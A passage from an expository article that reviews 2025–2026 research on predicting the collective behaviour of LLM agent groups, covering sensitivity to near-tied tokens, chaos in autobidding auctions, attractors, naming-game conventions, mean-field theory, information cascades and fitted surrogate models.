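In a later paper, *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) looked for the point where two discussions first diverge. They used the same small model, again with five agents and 20 rounds, and a question about how a country should pay for universal health coverage. In their explanation, when the two highest-scoring tokens have nearly equal scores, a slight disturbance can reverse their order, as rounding did with "know" and "have". The agent then writes a different word, continues from it, and adds the result to the transcript that the others read.

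To test this, they paused the model at chosen tokens in five of the agents' messages and altered its internal state near the end of the computation. The alterations ranged from a thousandth of the size of the state to its full size. The text changed within the next ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials (11.8%) at narrow gaps and in none of the 2,560 trials at wide gaps. As a check, 1,280 trials used an alteration of zero, and the model reproduced the original text in all of them.

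Much of the 11.8% comes from very large alterations. At full size, the text changed in 334 of the 640 trials at narrow gaps. Excluding the two largest sizes, it changed in 142 of 3,840 trials at narrow gaps and still in none at wide gaps. In a separate test, alterations that pushed the leading tokens' scores together changed the text in 43% of trials, while equally large ones that pushed them apart changed it in 2.5%. The contrast between narrow and wide gaps also appeared in five other policy scenarios and in a smaller model.

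A changed word may still have no effect on the decision. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai selected 15 cases in which an alteration at a narrow gap had changed the text, and let the committee finish its discussion. The wording continued to differ in all 15. In four, the agents' stated preferences or the decision changed later, and in three of those the committee made a different final decision. In 16 runs resumed without any alteration, the discussion matched the original exactly.

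So a single disturbance inside one agent can change the whole committee's decision. How often this happens is unknown. The 15 cases were not a random sample, so 3 in 15 does not establish a rate of 20%. The 10,240 trials all come from five messages, so they amount to far fewer than 10,240 independent observations. The alterations were artificial, and Shimao and Khern-am-nuai say these do not represent realistic rounding or hardware errors.

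They also did not run a single agent for comparison, so the experiment does not show that having several agents makes the effect larger. A single model writing a long text reads its own changed word too. They do not claim that the committee is chaotic. A flipped near-tie explains how a difference enters the transcript, but chaos would require differences to keep growing wherever the discussion went.

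### Proven chaos in automated bidding

Chaos has been easier to establish in groups of much simpler programs. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) studied autobidders, programs that bid for online advertising space on an advertiser's behalf. The advertiser sets a target for value per dollar. The program bids its valuation of each item multiplied by a number m, which it raises when value per dollar is above the target and lowers when it is below.

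In their simplest case, there are two bidders and two items. Each bidder values its favourite item at 2 and the other at 1, and both start with the same m. Each wins its favourite with a bid of 2m and pays the other's bid, which is m. It therefore gains 2 − m, and the update rule is:

m(t+1) = m(t) · e^(η(2 − m(t)))

The learning rate η sets how strongly a bidder reacts. At η = 0.9, the bidders settle at m = 2. At about η = 1.1, they alternate forever between 1 and 3. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that if η is at least ln 5 (about 1.61), the system has cycles of every length and infinitely many starting values whose paths keep coming close together and separating. They also prove sensitivity to initial conditions for a family of related auctions, and they construct an auction with a single bidder that follows the logistic map.

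The proof is possible because the update rule can be written on one line. The corresponding rule for a committee of language models contains billions of weights, and the evidence consists of runs that stop after 20 rounds.

The chaos in these auctions also depends on a large learning rate, and in the two-bidder example it disappears if the programs may not set m below 1, which is a natural restriction. A second set of results doesn't need a large learning rate, because bids change continuously instead of in steps. Anagnostides and colleagues designed an elaborate auction that imitates Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit known for its chaos, and numerically computed a Lyapunov exponent of about 0.142. A small error therefore doubles about every 4.9 units of time and grows from one millionth to 1% in about 65 units.

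A forecaster may be able to predict averages even when the bids are chaotic. In simulations with the two bidders, the seller's average revenue approached 4 per round in the chaotic case as well as the stable one. The update rule explains why. Taking logarithms and adding up T steps gives:

ln m(T) − ln m(0) = η · Σ (2 − m(t))

The value of m stays between fixed positive limits, so the left side cannot keep growing. The average of m must therefore approach 2, and two payments of 2 make 4. But chaos can change an average in other systems. In the auction that follows the logistic map, average revenue was close to 2 when the bids settled down or cycled, and far lower when they were chaotic.

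### Attractors

With a learning rate of 0.9, the same bidders are easy to forecast. A forecaster who knows only that they started near m = 2 can predict that they will end at 2, which is an attractor. An attractor is a state or set of states that a system approaches from many different starts, and those starts make up its basin. Near m = 2, each step multiplies the distance from 2 by 1 − 2η, or −0.8. The Lyapunov exponent is ln 0.8, about −0.22, and an error of 0.1 shrinks to less than 0.01 in 11 steps.

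If a system has several attractors, small differences can matter greatly at the border between two basins of attraction. Stein and Raidl give the example of a ball on the peak of a gable roof. A slight push decides which side it rolls down, but its path on either side is easy to predict. This could also explain why rewording a case changed the committees' decisions. If each of the three options is an attractor, most discussions might be stable, and only those that start near a border would be fragile. This would fit the high fragility in some scenarios and not others, but the experiments were not designed to distinguish this explanation from chaos.

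In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for attractors in 20-turn debates between two models on 20 controversial topics. They turned each message into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and style, then subtracted the average for its topic. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversations began in much the same region and moved towards a region characteristic of that model. This also happened when the agents had no side to argue, and when they repeated selected debates with three different seeds.

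One of their measures is weaker evidence than it seems. For each model, they divided the average squared distance between its final messages and those of the nearest other model by the spread of its own messages. The ratios ranged from 1.50 to 4.08, all above 1, which they interpret as separation. But that distance always includes the model's own spread, so the ratio can't fall below 1, and two models with the same centre and spread would score 2. The plotted paths and the repeated runs are better evidence that the regions differ.

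Debates between different models usually ended between the two models' regions, and on average the final messages were 24% closer together than when each model debated itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67% of the way towards its partners' regions on average, and Claude Haiku only 27%. Claude's partners also began to comment more on the conversation itself, as Claude does. A forecaster who knows which models are taking part could therefore make a reasonable guess about the style of a conversation. The positions the models took were less regular, as some models moved towards neutral views, some changed sides, and Grok kept to an extreme one.

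The simplest attractor in text is a loop. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) reports that most conversations between two models, started from various opening sentences, were coherent at first but ended with both models repeating almost the same sentence. Some conversations reached the 25-turn limit without falling into this repetition.

Random draws can free a model from a loop. Farid shows that if the repeated token's score exceeds a single competitor's by a gap g, the probability of leaving at that token is 1/(1 + e^(g/T)), where T is the temperature. For a gap of 3, this is about 4.7% at a temperature of 1 and 0.25% at 0.5. Each repetition also adds to the context, making the next one more likely, although in the small models Farid tested the gap eventually stopped growing. In one run, GPT-2 entered two loops, stayed in each for more than a hundred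 tokens, and left both. A forecast based on an attractor may therefore hold only for a while.

Early chance events have lasting effects in some collectives, but not in others, such as the large populations that always reach the same convention. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes parallel "worlds" in which agents made choices one after another, under weak or strong influence from earlier recommendations. There were eight worlds for each of 13 populations at each level of influence. If agents corrected early accidents, the options' market shares should have returned to what independent agents would choose. The gap between the two persisted over the observed runs, though its size varied across models and worlds.

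A simple model shows how this can happen without chaos. An urn contains one red ball and one blue. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of red always settles at some value, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. The first draw moves the expected final share from one half to two thirds if the ball is red, or to one third if it is blue. By the hundredth draw, the colour of the ball changes the expected share by only about one percentage point. A forecaster can't usefully predict the final share before the first draw, but after a hundred draws can usually predict it to within ten points.

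## Predicting a population from the measured responses of one agent

Full simulation runs every agent's model at every step, which is wasteful if the agents keep facing the same situations. Suppose 10,000 agents play a simple game in pairs, and each plays twice per round on average. A run of 100 rounds takes two million calls to the model, and 900 runs take 1.8 billion. If the rules of the game allow only 1,365 different prompts, almost all of those calls repeat an earlier prompt.

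A forecaster can instead give each prompt to a single agent in advance and store the probability of each possible action. The resulting table is the agent's response function. To simulate the population, a program looks up each agent's prompt in the table and draws an action according to the stored probabilities. If the table is accurate and covers every prompt that can arise, each outcome has the same probability as in a full simulation.

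For large populations, mean-field theory saves even more work. It replaces each agent's particular neighbours with their average effect, so the forecaster only calculates what share of the agents is in each situation. The calculation is as quick for a billion agents as for a thousand. Mean-field theory leaves out the details of the micro-state to predict a group outcome, as the coarse descriptions of irreducible automata do.

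### Conventions in the naming game

Most tests of this method use the naming game. Two agents are drawn at random from a population, and each chooses a word from a short list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they do not, and each then learns what the other chose. An agent remembers only its last few interactions. Its prompt does not mention the rest of the population, so it has a reason to match its next partner but not to seek general agreement.

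In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had live language models play this game in groups of a few dozen. The groups settled on a shared word without central direction. The groups also showed what the paper calls collective bias, in which a group favours one word even though its members show no preference when tested alone. This looks like a serious obstacle to predicting groups from single agents.

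In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) investigated the same effect with response functions. They limited the game to two words and each agent's memory to five interactions. Each remembered interaction can take four forms, since the agent and its partner each said one of two words. There are therefore 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible memories, including the empty memory at the start.

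Flint and colleagues prompted each model to write its word before its reason, so the word always appeared at the same place in the output. For each memory, they read the model's scores for the two words at that place and converted them into probabilities. They did this for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, using 11 pairs of words from a benchmark on social stereotypes, such as "her" and "his" or "short" and "tall". The resulting 44 tables have a total of about 60,000 rows. Simulations with the tables closely matched runs with live models. Flint and colleagues obtained GPT-4o's probabilities through OpenAI's public interface, so this kind of forecast does not require white-box access.

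They then ran 1,000 simulations of groups of 24 agents for each table and compared the winning words with the choices of an agent whose memory was empty. Sometimes the group amplified a preference the single agent already had. In other cases the single agent was neutral but the group became biased, or the group settled on the word that the single agent disfavoured. With "her" and "his", all four models had nearly the same preference at the start, but groups of QwQ and Phi-4 agents favoured "her" while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents favoured "his".

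Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents had to choose between "White" and "African", "African" won 59.9% of the time in groups of three, 72.0% in groups of ten, 98.1% in groups of 100, and practically always in groups of 1,000. Nearly every combination of model and words had a group size above which the same word won every run. This threshold was as low as two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for QwQ with "Black" and "White".

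Flint and colleagues conclude that collective bias does not simply reflect the tendencies of individuals. This is true if "tendency" means an agent's first choice, which is their measure of individual bias. But they derived each of these group biases from tables that describe a single agent. The first choice is only one row out of 1,365, and the other 1,364 record how the agent reacts to what it has seen.

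### How neutral agents produce a biased group

A smaller example, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. In every round, each agent hears the words of three randomly chosen agents and then picks its own word, A or B. It always picks A if at least two of the three words were A, picks A with probability 0.2 if only one was, and never picks A if none were. With no memory, it picks either word with equal probability, so it is neutral by the test above.

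Let p be the share of agents that said A in the last round. In a large population, the three words an agent hears are practically independent, so the share in the next round is:

p′ = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) + 0.2 × 3p(1 − p)²

The terms correspond to hearing three, two and one As. Starting from 50%, the share of A rises to 57.5%, 67.4%, 79.3%, 91.0% and 98.2% in the first five rounds. The neutral agents agree on A because of a single row in their table. The population can also overturn its agents' initial preference. If agents with no memory pick B 55% of the time, A starts at 45%, rises to 50.7% after one round, and goes on to win.

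The share stays constant when p′ equals p, which happens at 0, 2/7 and 1. Above 2/7, or about 28.6%, the population moves towards A, and below it towards B. A small group can start below this threshold by chance. If ten neutral agents make the opening choices, the chance that two or fewer pick A is 5.5%. With 100 agents, the chance that 28 or fewer pick A is about one in 160,000. The outcome can therefore be uncertain in a small group and almost certain in a large one.

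Whether a consensus can last also depends on the table. If nearly everyone says B, an agent hardly ever hears more than one A. Each A reaches three listeners on average, and each listener repeats it with probability 0.2, so the share of A is multiplied by 0.6 each round. If that probability were above one third, A would spread and the consensus on B would collapse. If the consensus on A were unstable in the same way, the population would never agree on either word.

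The mean-field theory of the naming game works the same way with 1,365 shares instead of one. If x(i) is the share of agents whose memory is in state i, these shares change according to:

dx(k)/dt = −x(k) + Σ x(i) · x(j) · P(k | i, j)

The sum runs over all pairs of states. P(k | i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i ends up in state k after meeting an agent in state j, and it follows directly from the response function. The term −x(k) accounts for agents that leave state k. Time is scaled to the rate at which agents interact.

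For most combinations, Flint and colleagues found either that only consensus on the winning word was stable, or that consensus on either word was stable and the winning word had the larger basin of attraction. The theory also explains why some populations never converge. For Llama with "less" and "more", consensus on either word is unstable, so a large population keeps using both indefinitely. With "old" and "young", consensus on one word is unstable and consensus on the other is on the border of stability, and large Llama populations again fail to agree. A forecaster can therefore predict from the table that no convention will form in such cases.

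The equation describes an infinitely large population, so it can be misleading below the threshold. Predicting what ten agents will do requires running the low-compute simulation many times and counting the outcomes. This still takes far less computation than running the model, but it gives only the probability of each outcome.

### Following a majority in groups of different sizes

In the naming game, an agent's prompt is the same whether the population has ten members or 10,000. *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2026) studies groups in which every agent can see all the others' choices. It also uses mean-field theory to predict the group outcome from one agent's response. But in these experiments the response depended on group size, because agents followed a given majority less strongly in larger groups. Beyond a certain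 size, the groups no longer reached agreement.

Weaker responses to the majority can prevent agreement. Suppose 52% of a large group favours option A, and an agent that sees a share x for A picks A with probability 0.5 + s(x − 0.5), where s measures how strongly agents follow the majority when opinion is almost evenly divided. Agreement can grow from a small majority only if s is above 1. With s = 1.5, the share for A rises from 52% to 53%, then to 54.5%, and keeps growing. With s = 0.8, it falls to 51.6%, then to 51.3%, and the group drifts back to an even split.

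A group of 50 agents might always agree while 1,000 of the same agents never do. A forecaster who measured s in the small group and applied it to the large one would wrongly predict consensus. In the naming game, by contrast, larger groups were usually more certain to settle on a particular word. Which pattern applies depends on what the prompt tells an agent about the rest of the group.

### Cascades among 1,000 agents

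Members of a real network see different numbers of neighbours. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tested whether this matters for information cascades, in which a post spreads because people see that others have shared it. Their networks had 1,000 agents, all running mistral:7b, a small open model. A few agents shared a political post at the start. Whenever more of an agent's contacts had shared the post, the agent received a prompt with the post's text and the number of supporters among the peers it follows. The agent then answered yes or no.

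An agent that refused to share a post could decide again when more of its contacts shared it, and an agent that shared a post never took it back. The prompt didn't include the agent's earlier refusals. For each post, the response function f(m, k) therefore has only two inputs. It gives the probability that an agent with k contacts shares the post when it sees that m of them have. Baumann and Starnini estimated each value from 200 separate queries.

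To predict a cascade, they needed the probability that an agent has shared by the time m of its contacts have. The agent faces a decision when one contact has shared, another when two have, and so on. It has still not shared only if it refused every time. Because the decisions are independent, the probabilities of refusing multiply:

F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k))

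For example, an agent with three contacts might share with probability 0.2 when one of them has shared, 0.5 when two have, and 0.9 when all three have. After two contacts have shared, the probability that the agent has refused both times is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the probability that it has shared is 0.6. After the third, the probability that it has refused every time is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, so the probability that it has shared is 0.96.

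The mean-field theory of cascades combines these probabilities. Suppose every agent has three contacts and responds as above, and 10% of agents share the post at the start. Let q be the probability that a given contact of an agent ends up sharing without that agent's influence. The contact either shared from the start or responded to its own two other contacts, so:

q = 0.1 + 0.9 × [2q(1 − q) × 0.2 + q² × 0.6]

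The smaller solution, about 0.164, is the relevant one because the cascade grows from the seeds and stops at the first balance it reaches. The same calculation for an agent with all three contacts gives a final share of about 20%. The post therefore reaches about twice as many agents as it started with, and we can calculate this without simulating any particular network.

### Two of ten contacts and 20 of 100

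Many theories of social contagion assume that people respond to the fraction of their contacts who have done something. If the agents did the same, 2 sharers among 10 contacts would have the same effect as 20 among 100. Baumann and Starnini found that an agent shared with probability at most 0.01 in the first case, but between 0.20 and 0.94 in the second, depending on the post. The model evidently responds to the number of sharers as well as the fraction.

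An agent with 100 contacts also gets more chances to share. Even if both agents shared with probability 0.05 at every decision, the one that had seen two contacts share would have shared with probability 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. For the one that had seen 20, the probability would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The content of a post also made a large difference, mainly for agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post in favour of gun rights, the agent shared it with probability 0.82. For each of the other three posts, the probability was at most 0.23. On a sparse network, where agents had two contacts on average, only the gun-rights post's reach jumped suddenly. It was enough for about 1.6% of agents to share it at the start for it to spread to 73% of the network.

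To measure the effect of ignoring the number of contacts, Baumann and Starnini averaged the responses so that they depended only on the fraction. The predictions were worst on their most uneven network, where most agents have three to five contacts but the best-connected has 155. The mean error in the final share of agents reached on that network was between 0.17 and 0.38, depending on the post. With errors that large, a forecaster could easily predict that a post would reach 60% of the agents when it reached 30%.

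The size of this error depends on how the average is weighted. The study's average counted each number of contacts once, so agents with ten or more contacts had 94% of the weight although they make up only 11% of the network. Weighting each number by how common it is, or by how often a cascade reaches agents with that number, still left an error, which was 0.029 in the best case. The direction of the error also varied. The averaged response usually predicted too much sharing, but for the gun-rights post on the sparse network it failed to predict the large cascade. A forecaster therefore can't apply a standard correction.

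Given the full response function, both the simulation without live agents and the mean-field theory closely reproduced the cascades of the live agents, although two of the posts spread slightly earlier among live agents than predicted. Baumann and Starnini stress that this agreement was to be expected. Their agents had no memory, and the prompt contained only the post, m and k, so f(m, k) described them completely. A serious mismatch would have pointed to inaccurate measurements or a programming error. The agreement is therefore not evidence that the method would work for agents that have memories and converse.

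The measurements also took about two million queries per post. An agent with k contacts can see anywhere from 1 to k of them share, so the number of situations to measure grows with the square of the largest k, which was 155. One full cascade on the uneven network needs at most about 6,000 queries, because the 1,000 agents have about 6,000 contacts in total and each new sharer triggers at most one decision per contact. The queries used to build the table would therefore be enough to run more than 300 full cascades.

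For a single network and a single starting share, full simulation may therefore take fewer queries to produce a rough forecast. The table saves queries when a forecaster wants to compare many networks, or when the population is much larger. Simulating one cascade in a network of a million agents with the same average number of contacts could take six million queries, but the table would still take two million if no agent had more than 155 contacts.

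### When neighbours stay the same

Mean-field theory can fail even when the response function is right. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, used the stored tables from the naming game to simulate up to 100,000 agents on networks, where agents could meet only their neighbours. They did not query any language models, so the simulations test the step from the table to the population, not whether the table describes live agents. But the same table should apply, since the prompt in the naming game never mentions the network.

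In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always led to agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. Both exceptions were for GPT-4o. With 10,000 agents, "she" beat "he" in every run when anyone could meet anyone, but "he" won 95% of runs when each agent had four fixed neighbours. Agreement also took up to 12 times as long on the network with four neighbours. A forecaster who ignored the network would usually have predicted the right word, but might have been badly wrong about how long agreement would take.

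The result for Llama with "young" and "old" is more surprising. No run reached agreement in populations of 1,000 or more where any two agents could meet, but every run did when each agent had four fixed neighbours. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the links before each interaction, so that each agent still had four neighbours but they kept changing, agreement disappeared again.

The mean-field theory wrongly predicts that this population will not agree because the product x(i) · x(j) in its equation treats the memories of two agents that meet as independent. If two agents have met several times, each one's memory contains words the other said, so their memories are correlated. Such pairs can settle local agreements that would not survive among strangers. The low-compute simulation keeps these correlations, as long as the forecaster knows who is connected to whom.

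### Committed minorities

A group can abandon an established convention if some agents always use another word, whatever their partners do. The critical mass is the smallest share of these committed agents that can overturn the convention. Ashery and colleagues found critical masses from 2% to 67% in groups of AI agents, depending on the model.

The example with words A and B shows why the critical mass can vary so much. It takes about 3% of agents committed to A to convert a population that starts by saying B, but about 15% committed to B to convert one that starts by saying A. The difference again comes from the one row in which an agent that has heard a single A sometimes repeats it.

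In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) added committed agents to the mean-field equation and calculated the critical mass for many pairs of words. The equation reproduced the thresholds found in random simulations of large populations. In small groups, the critical mass varied from run to run and changed with group size, but above a certain size it settled at a fixed value. In one population of DeepSeek agents, committed agents making up 3% of the population could replace one word with another, but the reverse change required more than 63%. So calling a convention stable makes little sense without naming the alternative it competes with.

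The critical mass also depends on the network. On the most uneven network that Passaro and colleagues tested, the median ranged from 3% to 35%, depending on where the committed agents were. A calculation that assumes any agent can meet any other gives the same critical mass for every placement, and for most of the models it overstated how hard it was for randomly placed committed agents to overturn a convention.

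### Populations of different models

All of these populations consisted of copies of one model. If a population mixes three models, each model needs its own response function, and the mean-field theory has to track each type's memories separately. This is not very difficult in the naming game, because a word is the same whichever model says it. In *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), populations of 24 agents combined a large, a medium and a small model from the same family, and each agent started with a memory full of its model's label. The paper plots one trial per family in detail, and in each of these the whole population adopted the large model's label.

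Prediction is more complicated when agents exchange explanations. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models classify short texts, for example as sarcastic or literal. Each model first gave a label and an explanation. When they disagreed, one model, the judge, reread both answers and chose again. An influence score of 0 means the other model's answer never moved the judge towards its label, and a score of 1 means the judge always switched. Most scores were above 0.5.

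A model's behaviour when tested alone was a poor guide to how easily other models could change its answers. Gemma 27B almost always gave a text the same label when asked ten times, but on the sarcasm task it had an average influence score of 0.89 as a judge. Small models often influenced others as effectively as large ones did. Laustsen and colleagues conclude that nobody can infer from models' individual properties how they will interact, so developers must test the combinations they intend to use.

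This conclusion is too strong if "individual properties" includes the full response function, because, as in any collective, the other model can affect the judge only through the text in the judge's context. The experiment shows that simple summaries, such as size or consistency, cannot replace the response function. Results also varied about twice as much between judges as between the models trying to persuade them, so even a rough measurement of the judge is useful.

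Further tests with two of the models show how much depends on the details of the prompt:

| What the judge saw on the sarcasm task | Qwen 72B judging, Llama 70B persuading | Llama 70B judging, Qwen 72B persuading |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers with explanations | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Both answers without explanations | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Only the other model's answer and explanation | 0.76 | 0.53 |

A forecaster who left out the explanations to save work would have been nearly right about Llama but badly wrong about Qwen. This would have been hard to know without measuring both models. These were also single exchanges between two agents, and nobody has yet used the scores to predict what a large mixed population would do.

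### How quickly the table grows

Whether one can measure a response function at all depends on how many different situations an agent can meet. Memory, free text and personas all multiply them:

| What distinguishes one situation from another | Rows in the table |
|---|---|
| Two words, last five interactions | 1,365 |
| The same, with 20 different personas | 27,300 |
| Two words, last ten interactions | about 1.4 million |
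| Ten words, last five interactions | about 10 billion |
| Two words, last five interactions, and one message of 100 tokens with two plausible candidates for each | about 10³³ |

Personas are the easiest of these to handle, because the table grows only in proportion to their number. For the cascades, 20 personas would raise the number of queries per post from two million to 40 million. A longer memory is harder to handle, since each additional interaction multiplies the number of rows by four in a game with two words and by 100 in a game with ten. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) had live agents choose among ten letters on networks of only 16 agents. If those agents remember five interactions, a complete table would need far more queries than the experiment.

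Some kinds of memory add no entries to the table. If the agents in the cascades could remember their earlier refusals, m would still determine what an undecided agent remembers, because such an agent has refused every time so far. The forecaster would have to measure the responses again with the refusals in the prompt, but could then multiply the new probabilities of refusing in the same way. The formula would fail only if the forecaster kept using the responses of agents without memory.

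A forecaster can also merge situations that lead to the same response. The agents in *Who Is the Influencer?* have 20 memory slots, which three labels can fill with about 3.5 billion different sequences. If only the number of times each label appears matters, these sequences reduce to 231 cases. But language models may give more weight to recent events, so the forecaster would first have to test whether changing the order changes the response.

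Merging is hardest with free text, because two messages that support the same position can have quite different effects. Sorting messages by position and measuring the agent's average response to each position can hide these differences. Laustsen and colleagues swapped the explanations of Llama 70B and GPT-OSS 20B, so that each model read its own explanation as if the other had written it. Both models gave more weight to GPT-OSS's explanation, regardless of which model it was attributed to.

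The main patterns may still hold when agents talk. In a variant of the naming game, Flint and colleagues let agents add a brief justification to each word, which was then stored in their partner's memory. Neutral agents still produced biased groups, and the bias grew with group size. But the researchers could test fewer population sizes because the conversations cost much more to run, and they have not established whether groups also overturn individual preferences in this setting.

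A program could fill in the table as it runs, querying the model whenever a new situation comes up and reusing the stored answer if that situation occurs again. In the naming game, it would soon stop needing the model. In a long conversation between agents that use tools and remember what they have read, almost every context is new, so the program would query the model at almost every step, which is effectively full simulation. A forecaster without enough computing power for that needs a simpler description of the agents, such as a model fitted to recorded runs of the group.

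## Fitted statistical models of agent groups

A forecaster who can't measure an agent's response to every possible context can instead record some runs of the group and fit a formula that predicts each agent's next choice from a few facts about its situation, such as how many of its neighbours said yes. This formula is a surrogate model, a statistical model that replaces the language model in a simulation and takes less compute to run. It is fitted to the situations that came up in the recorded runs, so its predictions for other situations are guesses.

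The forecaster first chooses the inputs and the form of the formula, which contains some adjustable numbers. A computer then adjusts these numbers to maximize the probability that the formula gives to the choices the agents actually made. During this fitting, the inputs for every round come from the recorded data. To make a forecast, the forecaster supplies only the starting opinions of a new group. The formula predicts the opinions after one round, these predictions become the inputs for the next round, and so on. An early mistake can therefore put the simulated agents in situations that the real agents never face.

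### A formula for 32 opinions

For *Physics of Agents*, researchers at Stanford and UC Santa Barbara recorded 9,600 groups of 32 agents over eight rounds. Each group discussed one question with two possible answers, either a competition mathematics problem or a political statement such as "Mandatory vaccination violates bodily autonomy". All the agents in a group ran on the same one of four small models, but each had its own persona, which was a short profile of a person for political statements and the worked solution to a different problem for mathematics.

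Each link between agents was friendly or unfriendly. In every round, an agent read its neighbours' latest messages in two lists, one from sources it tended to agree with and one from sources it tended to disagree with. The researchers then asked it for its answer five times and recorded the majority answer as its opinion. The agent also wrote a two-sentence message giving its position and main reason. It kept no memory of earlier rounds.

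The surrogate ignores the text of the messages. It counts a yes as +1 and a no as −1, and gives the probability that an agent says yes in the next round as:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−h)), where h = a·F + b·U + g

F is the sum of the friendly neighbours' opinions and U is the sum of the unfriendly neighbours' opinions. The agent's own leaning is g, which the surrogate calculates from the persona and the question. Suppose a is 2, b is 0.3 and g is −0.5. An agent has three friendly neighbours, two who say yes and one who says no, and one unfriendly neighbour who says yes, so F and U are both 1. Then h = 2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.8, and the agent says yes with probability 0.86. If one friendly neighbour switches from yes to no, h falls to −2.2 and the probability falls to 0.10.

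The researchers split the influence of neighbours into three couplings, one for having any connection, one for friendly connections and one for unfriendly ones. These combine into the two weights a and b, and the recordings can determine only those two weights. The formula has 19 adjustable numbers, including those that set g, while the smallest of the language models has billions.

The weight a ranged from 0.99 to 3.03 across the four models and two types of question, and b ranged from −0.47 to 0.73. In six of the eight cases b was positive, so even unfriendly neighbours pulled an agent towards their view, though more weakly than friendly ones did. A group is unlikely to stay divided into two camps that don't repel each other, so the weights help explain why many groups moved towards consensus. On mathematics problems, friendly neighbours with the correct answer also had more influence than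 those with the wrong one, consistent with the groups' tendency to become more accurate.

Physicists use nearly the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbours while heat disturbs it. To find out how close the groups were to disorder, the researchers divided h by a "temperature" and ran the fitted formula at 41 different values. At high temperatures the simulated agents answered almost at random, and at low ones their answers became fixed. The original formula's temperature of 1 was below the transition for every model and type of question. The formula therefore predicts that weakly held opinions will harden as the agents talk, and they did in the recordings.

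### Accuracy over one round and over eight

Agents rarely changed their minds, so a rule that copies each agent's current opinion correctly predicts 62 to 87% of next-round opinions. To remove this advantage, the researchers used balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for four groups: agents that changed to yes, changed to no, stayed with yes and stayed with no. The copying rule is right for every agent that kept its opinion and wrong for every agent that changed, so it scores 50%.

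On questions left out of the fitting, the surrogate scored 75 to 86% when it predicted one round ahead from the true opinions, and 61 to 77% when it predicted all eight rounds from the starting opinions alone. Copying scored higher on this second measure than on the first, at 53 to 65%, because the scoring compared each agent's starting opinion with its opinion several rounds later. The surrogate's lead over copying therefore fell from at least 25 points over one round to between 4 and 13 points over a whole run.

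The surrogate predicted behavior on new networks fairly well. The researchers fitted it to groups of GPT-4o mini agents on random networks, then tested it on three other kinds, including square and triangular grids. Balanced accuracy was 85 to 98% for one round and 60 to 89% for whole runs. Accuracy was highest on simple "low-rank" networks and lowest for mathematics problems on triangular grids, where the surrogate was less than three percentage points more accurate than a rule that ignores the network.

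A further experiment used a group of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both much newer than GPT-4o mini. The researchers refitted the formula to this group's own runs, on the same network, and its one-round accuracy was 82% on political statements and 80% on mathematics. This shows that the same kind of formula suits stronger models and mixed groups, but not that weights measured on one group carry over to another. For whole runs on mathematics problems, a simpler rule in which every agent responds only to the group's average opinion scored 70.9%, compared with 67.4% for the formula with couplings.

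### Four runs of the same group

The researchers ran every group four times with the same agents, network and question, so that only the random draws differed. They then sorted the runs by the group's average opinion at the start and end. On a scale from −1 to 1, they counted an average between −0.2 and 0.2 as a split. A group that started split could stay split or reach a majority, while one that started with a majority could keep it, lose it or reverse it.

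The four runs often ended in different categories. Studying the agents more closely could not have prevented errors on these groups, because everything a forecaster could know in advance was the same in all four runs. If a group keeps its majority in three runs out of four, even a forecaster who knows that probability exactly will be wrong a quarter of the time when asked to name a single outcome.

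For this reason, the researchers judged the surrogate on the mix of outcomes over all the test groups. They had it draw each opinion at random according to its probabilities, then compared the shares of simulated and real runs in each category. The shares differed by about 3 percentage points on average for mathematics and 5 for politics. The largest gap was about 10 points, for political discussions among Qwen agents. The surrogate made individual agents switch back and forth too often, but these errors seem to have largely cancelled out at the group level.

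Reproducing the correct mix of outcomes is a fairly weak test, though. Suppose half of all groups always reach a majority and the other half always stay split. A surrogate that gives every group a 50% chance of each would reproduce the mix perfectly but be useless for predicting any particular group. The researchers acknowledge that their result does not show that the surrogate puts a given group in the right category. Some groups' outcomes were also far from random. On one question, a group stayed on its initial side in all four runs on a random network and switched to the other side in all four runs on a square grid.

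A stricter test would compare the surrogate's probabilities for each group with the frequency of each outcome in that group's runs. Four runs are too few for this, since estimating even one of these frequencies to within 10 percentage points can take 80 or more runs.

### Better predictions of agents, but not always of groups

*Physics of Agents* fitted its formula to individual decisions, on the assumption that a formula that predicts agents well will also predict groups well. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) tested this assumption on 9,455 of the same runs, leaving out 145 with inconsistent records. Itkin fitted a series of similar formulas, each with more inputs than the last. The simplest used only the agent's present opinion, its starting opinion and the round number. Later ones added the group's average opinion, then the opinions of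 the agent's neighbours, then opinions from earlier rounds.

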